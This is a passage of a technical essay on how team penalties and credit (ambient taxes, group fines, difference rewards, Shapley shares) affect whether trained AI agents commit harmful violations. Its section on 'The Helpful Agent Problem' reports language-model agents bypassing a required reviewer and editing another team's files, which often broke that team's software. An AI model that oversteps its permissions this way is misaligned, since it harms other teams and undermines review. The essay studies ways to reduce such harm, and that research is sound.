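A designer could copy the rule by dividing each harm penalty among only the agents that broke a safety procedure. The designer would need a record of what each agent did, such as a log of which agents ran a check, but would not need to trace the damage to one agent. Golding shows that some error in the record is tolerable. If the court measures care imperfectly and the parties cannot predict the error, some standard will usually still produce efficient care, though the court will sometimes find careful parties negligent. If the parties know more about their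 care than the court does, how damages are divided matters again, and a right of contribution can produce better results.

The proof also counts the parties' savings as a benefit to society, which is a problem for designers who don't value what an agent gains from a violation. Suppose each agent in a team of ten gains 4 points by skipping a check, and the team does harm worth 20 if anyone skips it. The agents that skip it split a 20-point penalty equally. A lone violator has a net loss of 16, but if all ten skip the check, each is penalized only 2 points and has a net gain of 2. Golding's argument does not rule out this outcome, because the combined gain of 40 exceeds the harm of 20. Skipping the check is profitable for an agent whenever at least five of the other nine skip it. If each of the other nine skips it half the time, the expected penalty is just under 4, so agents that begin training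 with random choices start almost exactly at the point where violations become profitable. Giving every violator the full 20-point penalty would make skipping the check unprofitable regardless of how many others skip it.

Making a lone careless party pay for all the damage can also produce too much care. In another version of the lake example, Guttel and colleagues suppose that one factory's waste is enough to do the damage of 10. Preventing it would take both filters, which cost 12 together, so it would be better to have neither. But if one factory installs a filter, the other will too, because otherwise it would owe the full 10. The factories may therefore install either no filters or two. If the filters cost 4 and 8, strict liability always leads to two, because the first factory would rather pay 4 than even half the damage, and the second would then rather pay 8 than 10. In a team of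 agents, the equivalent would be checks that take more effort than they are worth, which is a smaller problem than harm but can make the team less useful.

### Charging every polluter for the total

A negligence rule can't help if the regulator observes neither the polluters' care nor their individual discharges. Fertiliser and pesticide that run off many farms into one river are a standard example. Kathleen Segerson proposed a solution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985), which she published as a journal article in 1988. The regulator measures the pollution in the river, x, compares it with a target, x̄, and charges each farm

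t(x − x̄) + k if x is above the target, and
t(x − x̄) otherwise.

The first term is a tax that turns into a subsidy when pollution is below the target. The second, k, is a fixed penalty for missing the target. The regulator can use either or both and can set different values for different farms. Economists call this kind of charge an ambient tax.

When k is zero and each unit of pollution does the same damage, the right tax rate t is the full damage per unit, not a share of it divided among the farms. If a unit does damage of 20 and there are ten farms, an extra unit from one farm costs each of them 20, or 200 in total. Each farm then bears the full damage from its own pollution, so it has no reason to leave the work of cutting pollution to others. Segerson credits Holmström with observing that this becomes possible once total payments no longer have to match total damages, and she saw no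 reason why they should match in environmental regulation.

This tax is equivalent to full broadcast of a penalty with private gains. The target only adds a constant to each farm's payment, so changing it affects the regulator's budget but not the incentive. Each unit below the target is worth 20 to society but costs 200 in subsidies, which is one reason Segerson considered combining a smaller tax with a fixed penalty. Training points cost nothing, so a designer can use the simple version.

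The fixed penalty works better here than in Holmström's model because pollution also depends on the weather. Suppose the penalty is 50 and the weather makes pollution vary normally with a standard deviation of 10. If every farm complies, average pollution is 10 below the target. A minor violation by one farm adds 5 and a major one adds 20. The chance of exceeding the target is then 16% if the farm complies, 31% if it commits a minor violation and 84% if it commits a major one. The expected penalties are about 8, 15 and 42, so the fixed penalty deters a major violation more than a minor one. But if other farms have already pushed the average 20 above the target, a major violation raises the farm's expected penalty by only about 1.

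An undivided tax, which charges every farm for the full damage, works only if each farm makes its own decision. If a unit of pollution does damage of 20, ten farms acting together would pay 200 for it and cut back much further than the damage justifies. The same can happen with copies of one network if the designer gives every copy the whole penalty and also credits each action with the sum of all the copies' returns. Training then maximises g − nf, where g is the gain from an act, f its penalty and n the number of copies. With ten copies, a useful act that gains 4 points and carries an expected penalty of 1 would score −6. Either method alone counts the penalty once, so a designer should use only one of them.

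### Ambient taxes in the laboratory

*Performance of the ambient tax* (Ammar, Ennasri and Willinger, 2011) reviews evidence from experiments with people, because no regulator had ever imposed an ambient tax at the time. Participants typically act as polluters who choose how much to emit, and their earnings depend partly on the group's total emissions.

Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, adapted an earlier experiment on team production to compare four payment schemes. Some used a fixed fine like Holmström's, which permits several equilibria, and others used a version of Segerson's approach that has only one. Spraggon found that such schemes could bring a group's total close to the social optimum, including under uncertainty and with experienced participants. But none made every individual comply, so some people who chose the socially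 optimal action still paid heavy fines.

In a separate analysis of individual decisions, Spraggon (2002) classified 66.7% of participants as maximising their own payoffs, 27.8% as pursuing some other preference and 5.6% as choosing at random. When the most profitable choice was not obvious, the average decision started at a more obvious choice and moved towards the most profitable one over time.

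Later experiments also found that groups came closer to the target than their members did. In six sessions, Spraggon (2003), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that groups whose members had different incentives to pollute could reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that total emissions were close to the optimum under two kinds of tax when participants could not communicate. Changing the pollution threshold that triggered the tax left average emissions the same but increased the losses from differences between individuals. In *The Regulation of Nonpoint Emissions in the Laboratory*, polluters differed from one another and, in half of the conditions, had limited information about their situation. In almost every condition,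 total pollution was still not significantly different from the optimum.

These results are more encouraging about total harm than about individual behaviour. A group can meet its target while some members pollute too much and others make up for them, but the harm ordering has to hold for each agent. Participants could choose between smaller and larger amounts of harm, a choice that Malenfant's query game cannot test. However, the participants were people, and about a third of them didn't maximise their earnings. Agents trained on the same payoffs might follow the incentive more closely, or might fail to detect it among the effects of their teammates' choices.

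Ammar and colleagues report that ambient taxes had worked better in experiments where pollution harmed outsiders than in those where it harmed the polluters themselves, though the two kinds of experiment differed in other ways. Harm to a team's users resembles harm to outsiders, while harm that also lowers the team's own task score resembles harm to the polluters.

### Punishing one suspect or the whole group

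Sometimes an authority can identify the offender only occasionally. Suppose it notices a harmful act with probability 0.9 and correctly identifies the culprit with probability 0.1. For each point of the written penalty, the culprit then loses 0.10 points on average under an individual penalty. Under a group penalty split equally among n members, the culprit loses 0.9/n on average, which is 0.18 in a group of five and 0.09 in a group of ten. The split penalty therefore deters more than the individual one in groups of fewer than nine, equally in a group of nine, and less in larger groups.

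The table applies these figures to the earlier minor and major violations. The minor violation has a private gain of 2 and a penalty of 5, and the major violation has a private gain of 4 and a penalty of 20. Complying scores 0.

| Penalty | Minor violation | Major violation | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1.5 | 2 | Major violation |
| Group of 5, split | 1.1 | 0.4 | Minor violation |
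| Group of 10, split | 1.55 | 2.2 | Major violation |
| Group of any size, undivided | −2.5 | −14 | Comply |

The minor violation scores higher than the major one only if the culprit expects to bear more than about 13% of the written penalty. The split penalty meets this threshold in groups of up to six members, and the individual penalty doesn't meet it. The culprit complies only if the expected share is more than 40%, which a split penalty provides only in a group of two.

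Economists usually assume that an authority would raise the fine if offenders were unlikely to be identified. *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, working paper 2004, journal version 2007) compares individual and group punishment on that assumption. In its model, one member of a group has committed an offence. The authority can fine a single suspect, who is the offender with probability p, or fine every member the same amount, rather than splitting one fine among them. Each dollar that an innocent person is fined has a social cost of σ.

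If the authority has no evidence and picks a suspect at random, fining that suspect deters crime as well as fining the whole group. In a group of ten, a potential offender faces an expected penalty of 10 whether the authority fines one random member 100 or every member 10. Either way, innocent people pay an average of 90 in total when an offence occurs. If the authority can find the offender half the time, an individual fine of 20 provides the same deterrence, and innocent people pay only 10 on average. Miceli and Segerson conclude that individual punishment deters better when the authority invests optimally in detection, provided that this makes it more accurate than a random choice.

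Miceli and Segerson's conclusion changes if the aim is to make the punishment fit an offence that has already happened. The authority has no reason to raise a fine just because the offender is hard to find. The best fine is the same whether the authority punishes one member chosen at random or the whole group, but only group punishment is certain to reach the offender. If fining one person at random does more good than harm, fining all n members has n times the net benefit. Miceli and Segerson use this result to explain why collective punishment was common in societies with little ability to investigate crimes and a strong belief in retribution. Old English law, for instance, made the residents of a village compensate a robbery victim if they failed to catch the robber.

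The equivalence between random and group fines may not hold in training. In the earlier example of standardised scores, training encouraged a violation that was penalised 10% of the time, however heavy the penalty. If a group penalty instead follows the violation 90% of the time, the average advantage falls from about +2.1 to about −2.1, as long as the violator's share of the penalty exceeds its gain. Under this kind of training, a group penalty can deter an act that an individual penalty with the same expected value would encourage.

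### The cost of punishing the innocent

Wrongful punishment also weakens Becker's argument for maximum fines and little detection. In Miceli and Segerson's model, raising the fine while reducing detection takes more from innocent people, so the best fine is generally below the maximum. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) argue in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* that punishing innocent people is a choice legal systems make, not merely an error. When the evidence points to a few suspects, society has to decide whether to punish all, some or none of them.

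Fairness to the innocent is a weaker objection to group penalties in training than in law, because a training penalty changes a number and nobody loses money or liberty. But σ, the harm from punishing the innocent, is still above zero because group penalties add noise to innocent agents' scores. This noise slows training, and it lowers performance if training stops too soon.

People can also avoid a group penalty by leaving the group. Segerson notes that farmers can't refuse a pollution tax but can give up farming, which limits how heavily a regulator can charge them. An agent can't leave its training run, but it may be able to decline a task or avoid delegating to other agents. If it can, heavy penalties for teammates' violations would give it a reason to do so even when cooperation would be useful.

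### Limited wealth and limited penalties

A firm with assets of 10 treats a bill of 12 and a bill of 18 as the same, because it will lose 10 either way. Kornhauser and Revesz show that joint liability can spread this problem from one firm to another. Suppose a firm with no assets dumps two loads of waste, since no fine can deter it. A second firm can dump one load or two, which would bring the total damage to 12 or 18. Under several liability, it pays in proportion to its waste, so it owes 4 for one load and 9 for two. Under joint and several liability, it owes the full 12 or 18. The table shows how much more it actually pays if it dumps the second load.

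| Second firm's assets | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the firm has assets of 20, joint and several liability makes it pay for all the damage from its second load. But if it has only 10, the same rule removes its reason to limit its waste, because the other firm's waste has already raised the bill to more than the first firm can pay. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect, and they conclude that neither rule is better in every case.

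Trained agents have no assets to lose, but designers sometimes put a lower limit on an agent's score to keep extreme values from disrupting training. Under full broadcast, a limit on each agent's total penalty can produce the same domino effect as the capped team score, because one teammate's major violation may push every agent to its limit. An equal split would leave room for further penalties, but only by making each one smaller. Unlike a court, which cannot increase a firm's assets, a designer can change the limit. If the limit applies to the penalty for each violation instead of an agent's total, an agent can still be penalized for its own act after its teammates have done harm.

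## Difference rewards: charging each agent for its own effect

The difference reward rewards or penalises each agent for its own effect on the team score. A designer who trains agents in a simulator can often measure this effect by running the task again with that agent's action changed. Courts and regulators, by contrast, often penalise a whole group because they can't find out what would have happened without one member's act. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described the difference reward in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), and several later training methods estimate it with less computation.

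### The definition and the ordering proof

Let G be the team score, aᵢ the action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ the actions of its teammates. The designer chooses a default action cᵢ, such as doing nothing, and agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The first term is the score the team earned. The second is the score it would have earned if agent i had taken the default action. Wolpert and Tumer's default sets every component of the agent's action to zero, which is roughly equivalent to removing the agent. They called the resulting reward "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

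To compare a less harmful act L with a more harmful act H, hold the teammates' actions fixed and subtract one difference reward from the other:

Dᵢ(L) − Dᵢ(H) = [G(L, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(H, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = G(L, a₋ᵢ) − G(H, a₋ᵢ).

The default term cancels because it does not depend on what agent i did. This is true for every combination of teammates' actions, so it is also true on average over their policies. The difference reward therefore ranks an agent's actions as the team score does, with the same gaps between them. Adding the same private gain to both rewards preserves this agreement, so the harm ordering holds under the difference reward exactly when it holds under full broadcast.

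The proof holds for any default action. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general version, in which the designer may subtract any function of the other agents' moves without changing how an agent's own moves rank.

### A team of five

In an example team of five, one agent's work adds 10 points to the team score. The agent can also commit the minor violation from the earlier examples (private gain 2, penalty 5) or the major one (private gain 4, penalty 20). Its four teammates together add 60 points on a good day and 30 on a bad day. The default action is to do nothing, which adds no points and does no harm. The scores in the table include the private gain.

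| Act | Full broadcast, good day | Full broadcast, bad day | Equal split, good day | Equal split, bad day | Difference reward, either day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 70 | 40 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Minor violation | 67 | 37 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Major violation | 54 | 24 | 14 | 8 | −6 |

Under an equal split, the agent earns the most from the minor violation, and the major violation earns as much as complying. The difference reward restores the penalties to full size, so complying beats the minor violation by 3 points and the major one by 16. Full broadcast produces the same gaps, but a major violation on a good day scores 54 while complying on a bad day scores 40, so an agent that tried each act once could easily learn that the major violation is better. The difference reward avoids this because each act earns the same on both days.

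Compared with full broadcast, then, the difference reward changes only the noise. When the agents' contributions simply add up, as they do here, it removes all the variation that teammates cause. In the earlier team of 100, an agent would need 8 trials of each act instead of 800. The difference reward also takes the 20 points from the violator alone.

Less noise can change the size of the penalty as well as the speed of learning. Standardising the private reward and the team score separately shrinks the penalty as a team grows. The difference reward contains only the agent's own variation, so the penalty would stay the same size in a team of 64 as for a single agent. But when only one attempt in a group contains a violation, less noise also makes that attempt more likely to receive the same standardised advantage however much harm it did. A designer who wants worse violations to receive larger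 penalties should therefore not divide by the group's standard deviation.

### Agreement and sensitivity

Early researchers used two tests to choose among rewards. One was whether a reward is "factored", which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines as meaning that an agent can never raise its reward by lowering the team score. The full team score and the difference reward both pass, so this test doesn't distinguish between them.

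The other test, learnability, measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action compared with everything else that affects the reward. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the difference reward usually has far better learnability than the team score. A variant called the aristocrat utility does better still, but it is harder to compute because it subtracts the average score over the actions the agent might have taken instead of the score for one default action. In general, no reward can do perfectly on both tests for every agent.

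Neither test checks for harm. A factored reward follows the team score even when that score rewards a harmful act. A designer who checks only the team-based reward will also overlook private gains. An equal split of the team score, for example, is factored, and it fails in the table only because the agent also receives a private gain.

Because difference rewards agree with the team score, they also preserve its bad equilibria. In the earlier example, a team of twenty loses 20 points if anyone commits a violation. When everyone else is already violating the rule, one more violation doesn't change the team score. The agent's difference reward for violating is therefore zero, and its private gain still makes the violation worthwhile.

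### What the proof requires

The team score has to rank harms correctly. If it includes the flat penalty of 4 for skipping safety checks, and the default is to run every check, then skipping one check and skipping all of them both have a difference reward of −4. Skipping all of them is still the best choice because it brings the larger private gain.

The designer also has to choose a default that doesn't depend on what the agent did. Otherwise, a more harmful violation can score better than a less harmful one. In the same example, with graduated penalties of 3 and 8, skipping one check scores −1 and skipping all of them scores −3 when the default is to run every check. Suppose the designer instead compares each violation with the next less harmful act, which may seem fairer. An agent that skips all the checks then loses only the 5 points beyond the penalty for skipping one, and its private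 gain of 5 cancels that loss. Skipping all the checks now scores 0, better than skipping one and as good as skipping none.

The fixed default can be a useless or even harmful act without changing how the agent's own acts rank. In the team of five, if the default is to comply, then complying, a minor violation and a major violation score 0, −3 and −16. If the default is to commit the major violation, they score 20, 17 and 4. The agent now earns points for a major violation, but complying still earns the most. A poor default can, however, fail to reduce the noise. Suppose a program passes its tests only when all five agents do their parts, and the default is to do nothing. The team with one idle agent always scores zero, and subtracting zero leaves the team score and its noise unchanged.

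Errors in the estimated counterfactual are often harmless too. An estimate that is always 7 points too high lowers the agent's reward by 7 whatever it does, and random errors only add noise. But an error that depends on the agent's act can change which acts earn more reward. For example, suppose a planning agent tells a teammate to delete the backups, the teammate obeys, and the team loses 20 points. If the designer computes the counterfactual by removing the planner's message from the record but keeping the teammate's deletion, the loss appears in both terms and the planner gets no penalty. If the designer instead runs the teammate again without the message, the planner gets the full penalty of −20. Wolpert and Tumer solved this by setting everything the agent's act could affect to a fixed value, which also keeps the act from affecting the subtracted term.

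Tasks with several steps have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The method in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) calculates a difference reward at each step and credits an action with the discounted sum of difference rewards from that step on. The proof applies to each step separately but not to the sum, because an early action can change the later situations in which the designer calculates the default.

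A difference reward can reward an agent for creating a danger and then removing it. For example, an agent might open a valve, which loses the team 1 point, and close it at the next step, just in time to prevent a loss of 10. Opening the valve earns the agent −1, and closing it earns +10 because the default of doing nothing would have led to the loss. The agent's total is 9, compared with 0 if it had never touched the valve, even though the team is 1 point worse off.

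The designer can avoid this by changing only the action in question and replaying the task to the end. If the agent opens the valve, it then closes it and the team ends at −1. With the default action, the team ends at 0, so opening the valve earns −1. A harmful default also becomes a problem in longer tasks if the designer adds up rewards step by step. If complying earns 20 points at every step, the agent gains by making the task last longer.

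### Replaying a wildfire

The most direct way to get the counterfactual is to run the simulator again. Tumer and Adrian Agogino did this in 2007 with an air traffic simulator, using one extra run for each agent, according to Moghaddasi's *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026). Moghaddasi built a simulator that can save any moment of a forest fire and replay it with different actions. In it, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random over a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses among 20 combinations of a move and a way of treating the ground.

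Each agent's reward is the amount of burning that its treatment prevented in that step. To measure this, the simulator repeats the step without the treatment but with the same random events. When Moghaddasi gave the two runs different random events, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger, and 47% of the measurements were negative even though no treatment could make the fire worse. If a designer measured harm that way, an agent that had done nothing wrong would often be penalized because the random events differed between the runs.

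Moghaddasi trained agents with the same learning algorithm on four signals, eight times each, and tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score is the average time the cells burned, with a cap for each cell, so lower is better.

| Training signal | Final burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replaying one step | 20.9% |
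| Estimate from a learned critic | 27.0% |

The eight runs for each signal used the same random seeds, and replay beat both the shared and local rewards on every seed. An individual reward was therefore not enough by itself. The local reward gives credit for work near the fire even if that work prevents no burning or repeats what a teammate is doing. Replay kept its advantage when Moghaddasi made the ground crews refill their water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground. With both changes, the burn score was 11.3% under replay and 21.2% under the shared reward.

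The ordering proof covers only part of this reward. The replay removes an agent's treatment but keeps its move, so the default depends partly on what the agent did. An aircraft is not allowed to drop water when a ground crew is within one cell of its target, and the reward does not penalize a crew that blocks a drop by standing there. Moghaddasi also tried replacing the whole action with staying in place and doing nothing. This gave the same reward in all 256 sampled cases, which suggests that keeping the move rarely mattered in this simulator.

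The replay also covers only one step, so an agent earns nothing for the later burning its firebreak prevents. Delayed harms would likewise go unpunished. Because training adds up the rewards from later steps, an agent could in principle, like the agent with the valve, gain by letting a fire grow and then fighting it. Burn scores were still lower, so any such incentive was weaker than the benefit of clearer credit.

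This is good evidence that difference rewards can help agents learn useful work. It is weaker evidence that they deter harm, because the agents could fail to help but could not choose a harmful treatment, or choose between a more and a less harmful one.

### Estimating the difference with a critic

Many tasks have no simulator that a designer can restore to an earlier moment. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), replaces the extra simulations with predictions from the critic described earlier. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that COMA in effect calculates the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. An agent's credit is the critic's prediction for the action the agent took minus the average prediction over the agent's possible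 actions.

That average is a baseline, so errors in it don't change the average update. The proof doesn't cover errors in the other term, where a prediction has replaced the real team score. If the critic's prediction is accurate for a minor violation but 20 points too high for a major one, the major violation's penalty of 20 disappears. Keeping the real score and using the critic only for the subtracted term would avoid this but leave more of the noise.

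Another problem is that COMA's original critic predicts returns from the full state of the environment, which the agents may not see. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls this incorrect and instead bases the predictions on what the agents have observed.

Moghaddasi tested whether critics like COMA's assign the right credit. For each of four trained critics, the simulator replayed all 20 of each agent's possible actions from eight moments to the end of the fire, 16 times per action. The critics predicted the team's return well, accounting for 91% to 95% of its variation. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 16 times larger than the credit measured by replay. With 64 replays per action, which made the measured credit less noisy, the critics' credit was 20 to 42 times larger.

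A critic can predict returns well and still assign the wrong credit because one agent's choice usually has a small effect compared with everything else in a fire. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on the critic, none of the 20 actions changed the result in any of the 16 replays, yet the critic still gave some actions more credit than others. Each critic also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these have different equipment and follow different rules. Untrained critics did the same, so training had not taught the trained critics these differences.

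Credit that is too large by a constant factor would not change the order of the actions, and many training methods rescale it anyway. Whether the critics ranked the actions correctly matters more, but Moghaddasi could not determine this. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, and the correct order was still too uncertain to judge its ranking. The poor training result does not settle the question either, because four of the eight policies trained on the critic's credit had stopped responding to updates. Removing the limit that caused this did not bring the burn score below that of the shared reward.

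There is still reason to distrust a critic's estimates of harm. Moghaddasi proves that, without other constraints on the critic, fitting it to the returns of actions that agents took does not determine its predictions for actions they didn't take. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, so the critic must estimate the value of nearly all of them from similar cases. Well-deterred agents rarely commit major violations, so the critic has the least data on the actions whose harm is most important to estimate correctly.

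### Removing one agent from a language-model team

Language-model teams are easier to replay than most physical systems because, as Moghaddasi notes, the text written so far determines the state. A designer can go back to any message and generate a different continuation, as long as the agents haven't acted outside the conversation, for example by sending an email.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use difference rewards to train pairs of agents on mathematics problems. One agent, the Thinker, writes some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer each problem without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the Solver's separate answer. It is +1 if the Thinker turned a wrong answer into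 a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.

The ordering proof still holds here because the Solver writes its separate answer without seeing anything the Thinker wrote, so the subtracted score can't depend on the Thinker's act. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policy gradients, that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. CCPO therefore gives the Thinker no new reason to contribute. Li and colleagues argue that it discourages free-riding because a redundant Thinker gets no credit for a correct answer, but their proof implies that a shared reward would, on average, move the Thinker in the same direction.

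The possible benefit is less noise, but it's doubtful that CCPO provides it. If the pair solves a particular problem 80% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 75% of the time, the variance of the joint score is 0.16. Subtracting the score of an independent attempt by the Solver raises it to about 0.35. Li and colleagues prove that the variance falls under certain conditions, but they compare CCPO with a shared reward that has no baseline. GRPO, which they use in their main experiment, already subtracts a baseline.

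CCPO then uses a function to squeeze the Thinker's credit into the range from −1 to 1. This can't change the order of two acts when every answer is either right or wrong, but it could if the team score included penalties for harm. If credit typically varies by about 1 point, rare penalties of 5 and 20 both become almost exactly −1, so the larger penalty deters almost no more than the smaller one.

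The Solver has no counterfactual, because without it the team would have no answer to score. CCPO instead trains it on a mixture of the joint score and the score of its separate answer, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has been helpful. The ordering proof does not cover this mixture. Using a fixed wrong answer as the Solver's default would only give it the ordinary team score minus a constant.

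The table gives the percentage of problems that each pair solved, first after training on the shared reward and then after training with CCPO.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.0, 61.0 | 51.8, 53.4 | 75.4, 77.6 | 78.0, 79.4 |
| AIME25 | not reported | not reported | 13.3, 10.0 | 13.3, 6.7 |
| AMC23 | 20.0, 35.0 | 25.0, 35.0 | 57.5, 45.0 | 42.5, 52.5 |
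| Gaokao 2023 | 43.9, 41.6 | 38.7, 39.5 | 57.7, 59.7 | 58.7, 57.4 |
| Minerva Math | 13.6, 14.7 | 16.5, 20.2 | 24.6, 26.1 | 26.8, 27.9 |

CCPO did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, which resembles the training problems. The largest changes are on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a 10-point change is four problems. With a different optimiser, GSPO, CCPO beat the shared reward in four comparisons, lost three and tied three. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not give the shared reward the extra computation CCPO uses. They do not claim their method is better for every model and dataset. The Thinker's average update is the same under both rewards, so the gains could also come from the Solver's mixed signal, whose effect the experiments don't isolate.

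### Telling agents which edit did the damage

Information about an agent's own effect can also change its behaviour without changing its score or parameters. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that work on separate tasks in one code repository. One agent needs a change to a file that the other owns, and only a reviewer is supposed to arrange such changes. When the reviewer stops responding, the owner often makes the change anyway, as a favour. The owner gains nothing from this, because the agents share no reward and the owner never needs a favour in return.

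Some of these favours break software that belongs to an absent team. In the tasks that Choudhury and colleagues call traps, the obvious edit does damage, but a more careful edit would help the requester just as much. For example, an owner can add a separate size limit for the requester's program instead of raising the limit for every program in the repository. The traps test whether an agent that bypasses the review does so in the less harmful way. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours in these tasks caused damage.

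Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using 200 trap tasks for each condition. In one condition, both agents lost 10 points for every failed test of the absent team's software, which is a full broadcast of the penalty. In two others, the agents lost no points but received a report after each task. One version of the report included the name of the damaging file and the agent that had edited it. The other also included the exact edit and a statement that undoing it alone would make the failed test pass. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of favours.

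| Condition | Safe favours | Harmful favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 87 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Shared penalty | 107 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Report naming file and author | 123 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Report also naming the exact edit | 138 | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty and both reports clearly reduced the damage. The differences among the three are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that naming the exact edit works better than naming the file. They differed more clearly in their effect on helping, with agents doing fewer favours under the penalty than without it, and more when they received reports. In one pair of matched runs, the penalty led an owner to withhold a safe change.

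The owner bore the full penalty and had no private gain from the harmful edit, so an owner that knew the consequences would have had no reason to choose it. The 34 harmful favours that remained were therefore probably mistakes. The repository's visible tests still passed after a harmful edit, and the penalty notice gave the number of failed tests but not the edit that had caused them. The reports identified that edit, but they also came with an instruction to take earlier failures into account, which may explain part of their effect.

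Choudhury and colleagues did not train the agents, so the results don't show what agents would learn from either a shared penalty or a difference reward. But the more detailed report uses the same calculation as a difference reward, comparing the result with and without one edit. A designer could turn that comparison directly into a penalty for the agent that made the edit, at least when undoing the edit would have prevented the damage.

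## Harms with several causes: overdetermination, joint causation and Shapley shares

Undoing one agent's edit doesn't prevent the damage if a teammate's edit would have caused the same damage by itself. In other cases, the damage requires both edits. The difference reward treats these two situations very differently, and so does its best-known alternative, the Shapley share.

An agent's Shapley share is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could have been assembled. For a harm, the calculation starts with every agent taking the default action. The agents then switch to their real actions one at a time, and each is assigned the harm that its switch adds. An agent's share is the average of these amounts over every possible order. If the default actions do no harm, the shares add up to the whole harm.

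### A harm of 10 with two agents

In both cases below, two agents can each act or refrain, and they refrain by default. In the overdetermined case, either act alone causes a harm of 10 and a second act adds nothing, as when both agents publish the same customer's address. In the joint case, the harm of 10 happens only if both agents act, as when one copies a password into a shared file and the other makes the file public.

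If both agents act in the overdetermined case, removing either act leaves the harm at 10, so the difference reward assigns each agent a penalty of 0. The Shapley calculation assigns 10 to whichever agent switches first and 0 to the other, which averages to 5 each over the two orders. In the joint case, removing either act prevents the harm, so the difference reward assigns each agent a penalty of 10. The Shapley share is again 5 each, because only the agent that switches last adds any harm.

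The table compares these charges with those under full broadcast and an equal split. When an agent's teammate acts, the extra charge is the agent's charge for acting minus its charge for refraining.

| Rule | Overdetermined: charge to each | Overdetermined: extra charge | Joint: charge to each | Joint: extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full broadcast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal split | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
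| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley share | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only the extra charge deters, and under full broadcast it matches that of the difference reward in both cases, as the ordering proof requires.

If its teammate refrains, an agent that acts loses 10 in the overdetermined case (5 under an equal split) and nothing in the joint case. Together with the private gain from acting, these figures determine how many agents act in a stable outcome, or equilibrium.

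| Rule | Overdetermined, gain of 4 | Overdetermined, gain of 6 | Joint, gain of 4 | Joint, gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full broadcast or difference reward | Neither or both | Neither or both | One | One |
| Equal split | Neither or both | Both | One | Both |
| Shapley share | Neither | Neither or both | One | Both |

In the joint case, a private gain of 6 is enough to make both agents act under Shapley shares, since an agent earns 6 by acting alone and 1 by acting alongside its teammate. Under the difference reward, an agent would lose 4 by acting alongside its teammate, so one acts, the other refrains and no harm occurs. This outcome requires some coordination. If neither agent can tell what the other will do, they can instead settle into each acting 60% of the time, which causes the harm in 36% of episodes.

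Shapley shares do better in the overdetermined case with a gain of 4, because they leave no stable outcome in which both agents offend. This advantage shrinks as the team grows. If three agents act and any one of them alone would have caused the harm, each agent's penalty is 3.33, which is less than the gain. Shapley shares also shrink with team size when a harm requires every agent's act. Because the shares must add up to the harm, each of n agents receives a penalty of 10/n, exactly as under an equal split.

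### Whether zero is the right charge

A defender of the difference reward can reply that zero is the true marginal effect. Once the teammate has published the address, a second publication does no further damage, and deterring it would protect nobody. On this view, a penalty for the second publication would punish the agent for a harm it didn't cause.

The reply is correct about each agent separately, but together the two acts caused a harm of 10, and neither agent was penalized. Neither has a reason to stop while the other continues, so the outcome in which both offend is stable. The team of twenty that loses 20 points for any violation had a similar bad equilibrium, but there a designer could have improved the score by counting every violation, whereas in the overdetermined case the score already measures the harm correctly.

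It is also stable for both agents to refrain, so the result of training depends on their starting policies. With a gain of 4, the difference reward favors acting once the teammate acts more than 60% of the time. With a gain of 6, the threshold is 40%. Under Shapley shares, the expected penalty falls more slowly, from 10 to 5, as the teammate acts more often. They favor acting with a gain of 6 only if the teammate acts more than 80% of the time, and never with a gain of 4.

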